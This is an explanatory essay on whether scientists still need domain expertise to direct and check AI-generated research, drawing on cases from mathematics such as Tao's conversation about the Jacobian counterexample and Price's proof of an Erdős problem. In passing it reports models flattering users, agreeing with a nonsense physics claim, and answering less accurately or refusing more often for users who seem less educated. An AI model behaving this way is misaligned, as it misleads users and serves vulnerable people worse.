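# Do Scientists Still Need Expertise to Direct and Check AI Research?

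## What would it mean for AI research to need an expert?

In AI-assisted research, a language model does part of the intellectual work, such as proposing ideas, writing proofs or analysing data. By late 2026 that part is often large, and some of the people who ask for the work could not have done it themselves. Researchers disagree about whether such projects still need a domain expert, someone who knows the subject. They disagree partly because "need" can mean several things and "research" covers several jobs that call for different knowledge.

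### Models, agents and proof assistants

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it first on a very large body of writing, then on tasks whose answers people or other programs can score. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. The text a person gives the model is called the prompt, and it can be a single question or a question with ten pages of background.

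An agent is a language model that carries out many steps by itself between human instructions. It might search the literature, write a program, run it, and use the output to choose the next step. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted work in mathematics and machine learning, describes agents that run for hours or days on a research plan while the researcher occasionally checks in and changes the priorities. According to the guide, if the plan lacks detail, the agent may spend too long on an unproductive direction.

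A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean or Isabelle, that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and symbols and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a formal proof must include them. Translating an ordinary proof into a formal one is called formalization, or autoformalization when an AI does it. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, states that the program establishes the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions that the proof uses. The program doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician meant.

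### Five jobs in a research project

Suppose Ana, a retired accountant, wonders whether swifts now reach her city earlier in spring than they did twenty years ago. She has an AI agent and a public database of bird sightings.

Ana has already done one job, *choosing the question*, and she chose it simply out of curiosity. An ornithologist would have known whether somebody had answered it before and whether the answer would affect anything of interest.

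The next step is *stating the question*. "Earlier" could refer to the date of the first sighting or the date by which half the swifts are back. Ana sees no great difference and asks for first sightings. Mathematicians also have to make their questions precise. Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, some of them ambiguous. Thomas Bloom, who collects them on a website, had to work out the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

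Somebody has to *steer* the agent while it works. Ana's agent finds gaps in the data for three of the years and proposes to fill them with records from a neighbouring city. This sounds reasonable to her, so she agrees. An ornithologist might have known that the neighbouring city lies higher up and that its swifts always arrive later.

The agent then reports that the first swift arrives three and a half days earlier than it used to. *Checking the result* means establishing whether it is correct, whether it is new, and whether it answers the question. Ana runs the program again and gets the same number, so she is satisfied. But suppose the swifts' habits have not changed, and each birdwatcher's first sighting falls at random, independently of the others, within the same twenty-day window every year. With n birdwatchers, the earliest sighting comes on average 20/(n + 1) days into the window.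 If the city had four birdwatchers in 2006, that is day 4. If it has 39 now, it is half a day in. The record has moved by three and a half days because there are more birdwatchers. The calculation is correct but answers a different question from Ana's, as anyone who had worked with sighting records would have suspected.

Suppose Ana learns of the problem, corrects for it, and still finds a shift of one day. Her remaining job is *understanding what the result means*. The shift might come from warmer springs in the city or from better weather along the route from Africa. She can't tell from the number alone which it is, or what to look at next.

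*Directing* means choosing the question, stating it and steering the work. *Checking* is separate, because a person can be good at one and poor at the other. In practice the two often alternate. In 2025 Ernest Ryu, a mathematician then at UCLA, used ChatGPT to work on a 42-year-old problem in optimization. The model kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful steps, and Ryu picked out the correct steps and put them in a new prompt. After about 12 hours of work over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. He used his knowledge of the field for both directing and checking, so it is hard to tell from an account like this which needed it more.

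A proof can also be checked without being understood. In early 2026 two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, together produced a Lean proof that settled Erdős problem 728. A person, Sothanaphan, then translated it into an argument that mathematicians could read, as *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) recounts. For some mathematicians, the readable argument is the goal. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, opens with a line from the geometer Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives a more practical reason in *The Mathocalypse*. He expects that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in a batch of AI proofs, they could use them for all sorts of other things, some with practical value. He concedes that this reason doesn't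 apply to anyone happy to leave the understanding to AI as well.

The list of five leaves out the work in the middle, finding the proof or running the analysis, which is the part models have most visibly taken over.

### Three meanings of "necessary"

The claim that AI research needs experts may mean that no good result is possible without one. This version is so strong that a single sound result from a novice would refute it. A novice here is anyone without training in the subject, however able or well trained in other subjects, so a prize-winning chemist would be a novice in number theory.

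A weaker claim is that an expert makes a good result more likely. Suppose that experts get a sound result in 30 of every 100 attempts and novices in 5. Novices would then succeed regularly, but experts would succeed six times as often. A single success from either group can't confirm or refute such a claim. Testing it requires counting the failures too, and people seldom publish those. The mathematician Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine that AI models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures."

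Two measurements, uplift and the base rate, bear on the weaker claim. Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an uplift study as one that compares people who have access to an AI system with a baseline, such as people who have only the internet. Running the comparison separately for experts and novices shows who gains more. The base rate is the share of a model's candidate results that are correct before anyone checks them. At a base rate of 95 percent, a novice who accepts every candidate will be wrong one time in twenty. At 5 percent, most of the work is telling the good candidates from the bad, and a novice who cannot do that has almost nothing useful.

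Others may mean that nobody will accept a result until an expert vouches for it, which can be true even when the result is correct. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that mathematicians built from research questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness in such fields is hard to establish without expert review.

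An expert's word is not always enough, though. Thomas Hales, an expert by any standard, proved Kepler's conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. His proof relied on computer calculations that other mathematicians could hardly verify by hand, and some doubted it. Hales and a large team then spent ten years on a formal proof in the proof assistants Isabelle and HOL Light, as Lee describes, and these programs provided the assurance that human readers could not.

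Some of the three claims can be true of a piece of work while others are false. Ana might, with luck, have asked for the right statistic and got a sound answer, though this was unlikely. Even then, a journal might have wanted an ornithologist to look at it.

### Knowing the subject, knowing the tools, being clever

Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject under study. People often confuse it with skill with AI tools and with general ability. Skill with AI tools includes knowing how to write a prompt, which model to use, and when to start a new conversation. General ability includes habits of careful reasoning that apply across fields.

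A 2025 project shows how easily these blur. Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and two mathematicians at Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes programs and gradually improves them, on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. They improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 problems and matched it for 36. Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the relevant area might have needed a few months to get any one of these results, while his team, who were not experts in many of the areas, took a day or two. They also learned to write better prompts. Encouraging the model seemed to help, though they could not explain why.

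The team lacked domain expertise on many of the problems, but its members had as much general mathematical training as anyone, plenty of practice with the tool, and colleagues at the company that made it. A person with none of these might have got nowhere, so the team's success doesn't show that novices in general would do well. Likewise, an expert who does well with a model may also be cleverer than the average user or have spent more hours with the software. A fair test of domain expertise has to hold general ability and experience with the tool roughly constant.

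### Complement or substitute

Better models could increase or eliminate any advantage experts have today. Expertise *complements* AI if it becomes more valuable as AI improves, and AI *substitutes* for expertise if expertise becomes less valuable.

Suppose that with this year's model an expert produces six sound results a year and a novice produces two, so expertise is worth four results. With a better model, the expert produces twenty. If the novice then produces ten, expertise is worth ten results, and it complements AI. If the novice produces nineteen, expertise is worth only one result, and AI has substituted for most of it. Both people produce more in either case, so rising output among experts doesn't show whether AI complements expertise or substitutes for it. The answer can also depend on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. When the novice produces ten, the difference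 grows from four results to ten, but the expert goes from three times the novice's output to twice, so someone looking only at the ratio would conclude that expertise is losing its value.

The answer may also differ from task to task. A model could make an expert's steering useless while making it more valuable to choose good questions, because each one would lead to an answer much faster.

### Where AI research stands in December 2026

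In mathematics, models have moved from school contests to the most famous open problems in about sixteen months. In July 2025 several of them solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. By the start of December 2026, AIs and people working with heavy AI assistance had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, writes djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers, fell on 20 November to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models. Alpöge announced the proof in four pages and published a formal version the same day, which ran to 17 million lines of Lean, according to Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*

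AI can also now produce mathematical results cheaply. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results from an unreleased model, to which it had given about 4,000 open problems. The company classes 63 percent of the results as full solutions and another 27 percent as solutions of special cases. Each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate very roughly that this computing costs $100 to $1,000.

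It is harder to say how much human direction went into these results. A result is autonomous if people supplied the question and generic instructions but no ideas about the solution. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays the company's statement that almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt. That would make them autonomous, as long as the prompts contained no mathematical hints. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten, as Leech and colleagues point out, so outsiders have to take its word for the other 362. An open problem is also a question that some mathematician has already chosen and more or less stated. The release is therefore strong evidence that models can work without much steering, but much weaker evidence that they can choose the question.

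Formal checking has sped up too. Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at the CNRS and Sorbonne University in Paris, and his collaborators translated a 145-page research paper of his into Lean in about 36 hours, while Hales's team had needed ten years for its formalization. Armstrong (2026) writes in *Autoformalization is now very easy* that such work went from merely possible to easy in six months.

Other sciences have no equivalent of Lean. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) attributes fast progress in parts of mathematics and computing to easy checking, because a computer can run a candidate program, verify a formal theorem or repeat a numerical calculation. Open-ended theory can't be checked this way. Many empirical researchers are in Ana's position, where repeating the calculation is easy but doesn't resolve the important doubt.

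Sean Goedecke's *LLMs reward expertise* came out in July 2026, before most of these results. It argues that experts get far more out of the models than other people do, even though everyone uses the same ones.

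## How does an expert get more out of the same model?

Goedecke, a software engineer at GitHub, thinks that the most important skill in prompting is expertise in the subject. He acknowledges that someone who has never learned CSS, the language that controls how a web page looks, can get passable CSS by asking a model for it. But he disagrees with the many people who conclude that working with a model takes no skill because everybody is talking to the same one. On many tasks, he argues, the model already has the information, and the hard part is telling it exactly what kind of solution is needed.

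Goedecke's main example is a conversation with ChatGPT that Terence Tao made public in July 2026. Goedecke writes that he could not have got as far as Tao did, even with unlimited use of the model. The conversation was about a counterexample to a famous conjecture, and Tao's messages make little sense without some idea of what it is.

### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) turns (1, 2) into (5, 2). It is reversible, because subtracting the square of the second number from the first recovers the original pair.

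Every such map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. It is negative if the map also flips the region into its mirror image, and zero if the map flattens it. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map is reversible nearby, meaning that two different inputs close enough to that point give different outputs. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible and its inverse is also a polynomial map. With one variable this is easy to prove, since a curve with constant slope is a straight line. The Czech mathematician Ludwig Kraus proposed a version in 1884 and Ott-Heinrich Keller gave the conjecture its current form in 1939, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

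On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a map in three variables that refutes it. He had found it with Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model, after a friend, Akhil Mathew, asked about the problem. The map sends (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

- (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy)
- y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Three different inputs all give (−1/4, 0, 0). The easiest is (0, 0, −1/4), where every term vanishes except the z in the first line. For (1, −3/2, 13/2), the product xy is −3/2, so 1+xy and 4+3xy both equal −1/2. The three outputs are then:

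- (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The last input, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), reverses the signs of x and y. This leaves the first line unchanged and flips the sign of every term in the other two, so each still adds up to zero. You can't tell from the output (−1/4, 0, 0) which input produced it, so the map isn't reversible.

The determinant is −2 everywhere. This is easy to see at the origin, because when x, y and z are all tiny, their products are negligible and the map is very nearly (z, y, 2x). Swapping two coordinates makes a mirror image, which gives the minus sign, and doubling one of them doubles the volume. Elsewhere the calculation is longer but routine. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked both the determinant and the collision in the proof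 assistant Isabelle. They also extended the counterexample to any larger number of variables by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The conjecture remains open for two variables.

### What Tao wanted to know

The check proves that the conjecture is false but doesn't explain why such a map exists. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Tao calculates that the determinant could have had 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which have to vanish. Three polynomials of degree seven in three variables have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map, so there had to be some structure behind it.

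Others were already looking for that structure. Andy Jiang posted a geometric explanation within a day, also with the help of AI, as *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is affine space* (2026) recounts. Tao set himself the exercise of rewriting the geometric explanation with as little advanced geometry as possible.

His version starts from multiplying polynomials. Multiplying (t − 1) by (t − 2)(t − 3) gives a cubic with roots 1, 2 and 3. The cubic alone doesn't show which two factors produced it, because (t − 2) times (t − 1)(t − 3) gives the same cubic, and so does (t − 3) times (t − 1)(t − 2). But if we know that the linear factor was t − 1, and the cubic then changes slightly so that its roots are 1.01, 1.98 and 3.02, the new linear factor must be t − 1.01. As long as the linear and quadratic factors never share a root, multiplication can therefore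 be reversed for small changes but not overall, which is what a counterexample needs.

The dimensions still don't match, since the two factors have five coefficients between them and the cubic has four. Tao imposes two conditions that leave three dimensions on each side. The pairs of factors that satisfy them form a curved three-dimensional set inside a five-dimensional space, whereas the conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space. With the right choice of conditions, however, polynomial formulas convert the curved set into ordinary space and back. Tao calls this a miracle. He could confirm it by algebra, but he wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

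### Saying exactly what is missing

*Brute intelligence*, an essay on AI and trial and error, reproduces two of Tao's messages to ChatGPT. In one, he considers a five-variable version of the construction, whose determinant is a single term instead of a long sum. He understands why, but not why the determinant is still a single term after he fixes two quantities and eliminates two of the variables. He "would have expected some sort of Schur's complement type operation to appear." A Schur complement is the standard correction to a matrix when some of its variables are eliminated.

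Someone who had followed less of the argument might have asked why the determinant is constant. ChatGPT could have answered that correctly by multiplying everything out, without helping the person understand why it works. Tao instead said which part he understood and which step bothered him, so a useful reply had to explain where the correction went.

He was just as particular about the kind of explanation he would accept. Partway through, he asked ChatGPT to keep looking for a geometric account of the miracle that avoided "coordinates or other unmotivated constructions." According to his blog post, he never got one that fully satisfied him, so a precise request was apparently not enough. *Divisors in projective bundles* gave a coordinate-free explanation in August.

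Goedecke can be this precise with a model when he works on a system he maintains at GitHub. He can ask it whether the program already does some task elsewhere, or ask it to put the problem in terms his colleagues use. He can't be this specific about the Jacobian conjecture. He would rather know the particular codebase than have a deep general understanding of software. If he is right, general ability is a poor substitute for domain expertise, since a brilliant programmer who is new to the codebase wouldn't know what the program already does.

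Part of the skill is easy to teach. *Use of AI in mathematical research* (2026), a guide for students by the MIT mathematician Pavel Etingof, recommends having a cheaper mode of the model repeat the question back before paying for an expensive mode. This catches cases where the model has misread the question. It wouldn't have helped Ana, the amateur with the swift records, because the model would have repeated "first sightings" back to her accurately and she would have agreed.

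### Does expert vocabulary improve the answer?

Tao's messages are short and full of technical terms. Goedecke noticed that ChatGPT's replies to Tao were also much more concise than those he gets when he asks about mathematics. He thinks Tao's wording signals expertise, so the model stops explaining things as it would to an amateur. Some users also think expert wording makes the answers more accurate. One participant recalled a prompting guide with this advice in a discussion under lukebuehler's comment on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The reasoning was that a model predicts text, and correct information is more likely to appear near expert terms than near lay ones.

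A change in tone is easy to see in a transcript, but detecting a change in accuracy takes an experiment. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave models from four families 2,410 factual questions. The instructions used 162 roles, assigned either to the model or to the person it was talking to. Adding a role did not improve accuracy overall. Basil and colleagues (2025) found much the same in *Playing Pretend*, which tested six models on difficult multiple-choice questions. Telling a model that it was an expert in the relevant field gave no reliable benefit, and telling it that it was a layperson or a toddler often made its answers worse.

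Most of these prompts cast the model as the expert. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) came closer to Tao's situation in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They put a short biography of an invented user before each question and varied the user's education, country and command of English while keeping the questions the same. The three models they tested, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama 3, were less accurate for users with less education or weaker English. Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer about 11 percent of the questions when the user was a less educated non-native speaker, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography.

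So signs of who is asking can affect a model's accuracy. The clearest effect is lower accuracy when the user seems uneducated, while a gain from seeming expert is harder to find. All these experiments tested models that are now old, on single questions with known answers. None included a conversation like Tao's, where the wording of each message could affect the next twenty replies.

In its January 2026 Economic Index, a report on how people use Claude, Anthropic had Claude estimate how many years of schooling a person would need to understand the users' prompts and Claude's replies in real conversations. The two estimates correlated at 0.925 across countries and 0.928 across US states, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Anthropic took this as a sign that the way people prompt the model affects how effective it can be. But the figures can't separate the effect of wording from that of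 topic, since a question about protein folding will get a reply that is hard to read however the user words it. Averages over whole countries or states also tend to correlate more strongly than individual conversations do. Most importantly, the estimates don't measure whether a reply is correct, so a wrong answer in technical language would still score high.

A novice can copy the signals of expertise. Etingof advises students to begin by saying that they are mathematics students doing research on a certain subject, which anyone could type. In the Hacker News discussion, one participant suggested having another model rewrite prompts in Tao's style, but hadn't tried it. Another, who hadn't tried it either, replied that the result would probably resemble the writing of mathematical cranks, which models are also trained on in large amounts.

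A change of tone alone would help Tao, because he could read a terse reply quickly and see each step of the argument. An amateur would find the same reply harder to use than a long, patient one. Perhaps Tao's vocabulary helped him mostly by changing the tone.

### Noticing what looks wrong

When a reply looked wrong to Tao, he pushed back without quite contradicting it. Goedecke quotes him as telling the model that something "looks more complex than I was hoping for." This wording may matter because models tend to please their users, as a participant in the Hacker News discussion warned. If an expert says flatly that a step is wrong, the model may apologize and retract it even when it was correct, whereas a remark about complexity leaves room for the model to defend the step.

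It is harder to recognize that a correct answer is too complicated. A novice would have had no reason to expect a better explanation than "they all cancel," but Tao had one because he knew that far more terms had to vanish than there were coefficients to adjust.

Outright errors can also be hard to see. In the same discussion, a participant described giving Claude Opus 4.8 undergraduate algebra notes that correctly called something the smallest *non-trivial* case. Claude missed the word "non-trivial" and corrected an error that wasn't there, but the participant knew enough to ignore the correction. Another person deliberately proposed to ChatGPT that dark energy comes from the Higgs field, and the model agreed. This person was almost certain the idea was nonsense but, not being a physicist, couldn't say why. A third, who had used a model to research medical problems, found that the danger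 was in what it left out, such as symptoms to watch for. These are anecdotes from anonymous users, and nobody reports the conversations in which a novice was right to trust the answer.

Sometimes no expertise is necessary. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) recounts that two days after Alpöge's announcement, Claude was still telling a user that nobody had found a counterexample. In an informal test that supplied the map and the three points, seven models confirmed the counterexample and five rejected it. Anyone who can multiply fractions could have shown those five models that the map sends all three points to the same place. But this works only because the result is so simple to check, and Tao's question had no such check.

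### Choosing the next step

According to Goedecke, Tao made several leaps himself and almost never took the model's advice about where to go next. The other message in *Brute intelligence* shows one of these leaps. Tao had noticed a symmetry in the map. Doubling x, halving y and dividing z by four leaves xy unchanged, reduces the first output to a quarter, halves the second and doubles the third. Any other nonzero scaling factor works the same way.

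With a factor of −1, the symmetry reverses the signs of x and y, which is why two of the three colliding points are mirror images. Because of the symmetry, the determinant also can't change when the inputs scale this way, so for nonzero x it depends on only two quantities, xy and x²z. Tao wrote that the symmetry seemed to "collapse the 3d jacobian to a sort of twisted 2d jacobian." He asked whether there was a general theory of such things and why the map had these particular scaling factors.

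ChatGPT could presumably have found the symmetry if he had asked, but he had to think of looking for one and then see that reducing three variables to two was worth pursuing. Etingof's guide suggests this is hard for beginners. He recommends asking a model to propose research questions, but warns that students may be unable to judge which are good and should ask a mentor first.

Experience can also supply a starting point. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), a mathematician starts with the polynomial x + x²y, tries its simplest natural extension, x + x²y + x³z, and uses that as the third output of a map. Elementary steps then lead to essentially Alpöge's map, whose third line is the same polynomial with different coefficients. But the paper came out in September, when mathematicians already knew that a counterexample existed and what it looked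 like, which makes it much easier to choose a good starting point.

A conversation from the same week seems to show that steering is unnecessary. Dmitry Rybin, a mathematician and startup founder, used ChatGPT to disprove a different conjecture. According to *Brute intelligence*, he opened with an instruction that included "You should do a breakthrough" and sent only three more messages. All three told the model to continue until it had a complete counterexample, and none contained a mathematical idea.

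In the Hacker News discussion, one participant thought this showed that impressive results don't require much expertise. Another wasn't impressed with the steering and pointed out that Tao had been trying to understand something. The difference between Tao's goal and Rybin's matters more than the quality of the prompts. Rybin wanted a counterexample, which either works or doesn't, so the model could keep trying and testing without him. Tao wanted an explanation that would satisfy a mathematician, which the model could check only with Tao. Expert steering is therefore likely to matter most when nobody can define success in advance.

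Rybin did use some expertise, though. He knew of a suitable conjecture and that the partial results he was getting weren't enough. He asked for an "unconditional" counterexample, one that doesn't depend on unproved assumptions. A novice might have stopped at the first partial result and announced it.

### How much one conversation can prove

Tao is a highly unusual user. He was a full professor at 24 and won the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, at 31. His success with ChatGPT might come from his knowledge of this kind of mathematics, from sheer ability or from practice with the tool. OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026) describes how he had moved over about a year from cautious experiments with AI to regular use. In his blog post, he says he prefers the language of analysis to that of algebraic geometry because of his background. His results may therefore reflect exceptional mathematical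 ability, applied at the edge of his field, as much as domain expertise.

Nobody gave a novice the same task, either. Goedecke says, plausibly, that he couldn't have matched Tao, but he doesn't report trying. A fair comparison would need novices of similar ability working on the same question with the same model, and judges who didn't know whose explanation they were reading. Tao also switched to ChatGPT's paid Pro mode mid-conversation, so the claim that everyone uses the same model isn't quite accurate here. Comparisons across many users, such as the one based on usage records from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, don't depend on a single genius but have other weaknesses.

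Finally, experts have an obvious reason to like Goedecke's conclusion, because it reassures them about their own value. Some readers told him they were suspicious of it for that reason. In a version of the essay that the publisher O'Reilly reprinted, Goedecke agrees that the suspicion is sensible and adds that by the time anyone studies the matter, the situation will probably have changed again. He may well be right, but then an example from July 2026 could also be out of date within months, which weakens his prediction that human expertise will stay useful as models get stronger.

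Other readers objected that OpenAI had obtained new mathematics with prompts that showed no expertise. Goedecke replied that the company has a team of expert mathematicians who check and filter the model's proposals, and that nobody can currently skip this step. His essay was about prompting, but here he defended the need for experts to check results and conceded that in these cases the model had needed little expert direction to produce them.

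## Can someone without expertise get a new result?

In April 2026, Liam Price, who was 23, used ChatGPT to prove a conjecture from 1966 that professional mathematicians had failed to prove. Unlike OpenAI, he had no team of expert mathematicians. He had no formal training in mathematics and had not been to university, as Castelvecchi reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026).

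### One prompt on a Monday afternoon

The conjecture is number 1196 on Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős problems. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. For example, {4, 6, 9} is primitive but {3, 6, 10} isn't, because 3 divides 6. Erdős gave each set a score, the sum of 1/(a log a) over all its members a. Jared Lichtman, now at Stanford, proved in his doctoral thesis that no primitive set scores higher than the set of all primes, which scores about 1.64. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that the maximum score falls to 1 as the set's smallest member grows. Lichtman tried to prove this too, but could only show that the maximum falls to about 1.399 or lower.

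Price knew none of this history. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, he was giving Erdős problems to ChatGPT on an idle Monday afternoon, as he sometimes did, to see what it produced. His prompt appears in pr337h4m's Hacker News thread, *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. Price told GPT-5.4 Pro not to search the internet and said the task was a test of its ability to craft "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs." He pasted in the problem, asked for a full proof or disproof, and reminded the model that the argument might need creative elements. It replied after 80 minutes and 17 seconds.

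The idea is easiest to see in a version that Price, Lichtman, Terence Tao and five others worked out afterwards, in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a random process that starts at 1 and keeps multiplying, so that each number it visits divides the next. Such a process can visit at most one member of a primitive set, so the chance that it visits some member is the sum of the chances for each one. With the right choice of probabilities, it visits any large number n with a probability very close to 1/(n log n), which makes that sum almost exactly the score. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the score can't be much more than 1.

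The right probabilities come from a formula that was well known in related parts of mathematics, but nobody had thought to use it for this problem. Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves, and that they had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one."

Price could tell only that the reply looked right. He sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who realized that it was special and alerted experts. Barreto also used software from Math Inc. to translate the proof into Lean. Lichtman called the model's write-up "quite poor" and said it took an expert to understand what it meant. He and Tao then shortened it.

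Their work led to further results because the idea had other uses. Alexeev and colleagues use it to give a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes, and to prove a corrected version of a conjecture that specialists had regarded as a master theorem for the area. The experts contributed more to some of these results. For the theorem about the primes, people supplied a version of the random process and suggested two of the lemmas, with assistance from GPT-5.4 Pro.

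Price's proof shows that someone can get a good result without an expert to direct the model. But Price had practice with ChatGPT and a friend, Barreto, who knew more mathematics than he did. The two had helped start the trend of trying AI on Erdős problems in late 2025, and according to Castelvecchi they routinely had ChatGPT look for errors in its own proofs and try again. One participant in the Hacker News discussion apparently had neither the practice nor such a friend. This person ran the prompt in ChatGPT's Pro mode, got an answer in 20 minutes, and wished they knew enough mathematics to tell whether it worked.

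### Gowers keeps his mathematics to himself

Timothy Gowers is a Fields medallist who works in combinatorics, but in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) he describes getting new results without using his expertise to guide the model. He took the problems from a paper by the number theorist Mel Nathanson.

The problems are about sumsets. The sumset of a set of whole numbers contains every sum of two members, including each member added to itself. The set {0, 1, 2} has the sumset {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, with five numbers, because 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 are equal. The set {0, 1, 3} has the sumset {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6}, with six. Nathanson had shown how to build a set of k numbers with any possible sumset size, using no number above 2^k − 1. He asked whether smaller numbers would work.

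Gowers thinks that Nathanson's method ultimately relies on the powers of 2, whose sums are all different but which grow very quickly. After 17 minutes, ChatGPT produced a construction that uses another well-known kind of set, with the same property but much smaller numbers. The largest number in the construction grows only like k². When k is 20, k² is 400 and 2^k is about a million.

Gowers then asked about sums of h members, where h can be more than two. This problem is much harder. The best existing result, by the MIT student Isaac Rajagopal, used sets whose numbers grew exponentially with k. ChatGPT took about 17 minutes to reduce this growth to exponential in roughly the square root of k, and about 48 more to write up the result. Rajagopal considered the improvement routine. Gowers next asked for a polynomial bound, such as k³ or k¹⁰, where the power stays fixed as k grows. After about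 14 minutes, ChatGPT reported that this looked possible if a few technical statements held. It checked them in about 9 minutes and wrote a preprint in about 32. The work on general h took just under two hours in total.

A polynomial bound can still be enormous. In the version Rajagopal works out in a guest section of the post, the bound for sums of three members is about k²⁷⁰, which is smaller than 2^k only when k is above roughly 3,100. Nobody knows the true value. But any exponential eventually overtakes any polynomial, so the new bound is a qualitative improvement.

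Rajagopal's sets include runs such as 1, 4, 16, 64, where four copies of each number add up to the next. He needed these coincidences to get the right sumset sizes, but a long run reaches huge numbers. ChatGPT replaced the run with pairs of numbers, u and 4u, choosing modest values of u with no simple additive relations among them. Each pair still has the coincidence, but no number has to be very large. Rajagopal called the idea "original and clever" and wrote that he would have been proud to find it after a week or two of thought.

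Gowers checked the first result, about sums of two members, himself. Although he is a Fields medallist in a neighbouring area, he would have had to study Rajagopal's paper before checking the harder one, so he sent ChatGPT's preprint to Nathanson, who forwarded it to Rajagopal. Rajagopal judged the final version almost certainly correct, both line by line and in its ideas. Checking the harder result therefore required knowledge of this particular construction.

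An expert may also have steered the model. Gowers writes that his own mathematical input was zero, and that he still doesn't know how to get round what he took to be the main difficulty. But Rajagopal recalls asking ChatGPT, through Gowers, whether there were sets with sumset sizes like those of his runs but made of numbers of only polynomial size. If the question reached the model in that form, the person who knew the problem best had told it what to look for. Gowers also chose the source shrewdly, knowing that papers of this type raise more questions than their authors have time to think about, so some are likely to be fairly easy.

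### What OpenAI typed

OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, from July 2026, is more useful for studying how people direct AI because the company published the whole prompt. A graph is a network of points joined by edges, and a cycle is a loop that doesn't repeat a point or an edge. A cycle double cover is a set of cycles that together use every edge exactly twice. For example, in a square with one diagonal, the two triangles and the outline of the square form a cycle double cover. A bridge is an edge whose removal would disconnect part of the graph. No cycle can contain a bridge, so a graph with a bridge has no cycle double cover. In the 1970s, several mathematicians conjectured that every graph without a bridge has one.

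The table sorts the instructions in OpenAI's *Prompt used for "A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture"* by the knowledge needed to write them.

| Instruction to the model | Knowledge needed to write it |
|---|---|
| Use these definitions of graph, bridge, cycle and double cover, including the cases of parallel edges and disconnected graphs | Graph theory |
| Assume that a complete proof exists | None, but it is a bet on the answer |
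| Prove the statement without extra assumptions, such as that the graph is planar | Graph theory |
| Don't count partial results, such as proofs for special classes of graph or reductions to another unproved conjecture | Graph theory for some examples, general mathematics for others |
| Use up to 64 agents at once, without fixed assignments | Research management |
| Begin with varied approaches, such as flows, embeddings and structural induction | Research management, plus graph theory for the list |
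| Don't tell most agents which approach is in favour, keep a register of approaches, and move agents away from crowded ones | Research management |
| Mark an approach as blocked if it depends on a lemma as hard as the conjecture | General mathematics |
| Have adversarial agents check every proof for seven particular errors | Graph theory |
| Reject vague optimism and claims that an unproved step is "routine" | General mathematics |
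| Work for at least 8 hours and return only with a complete proof | Research management |
| Don't search for a solution or answer that the problem is open | Research management |

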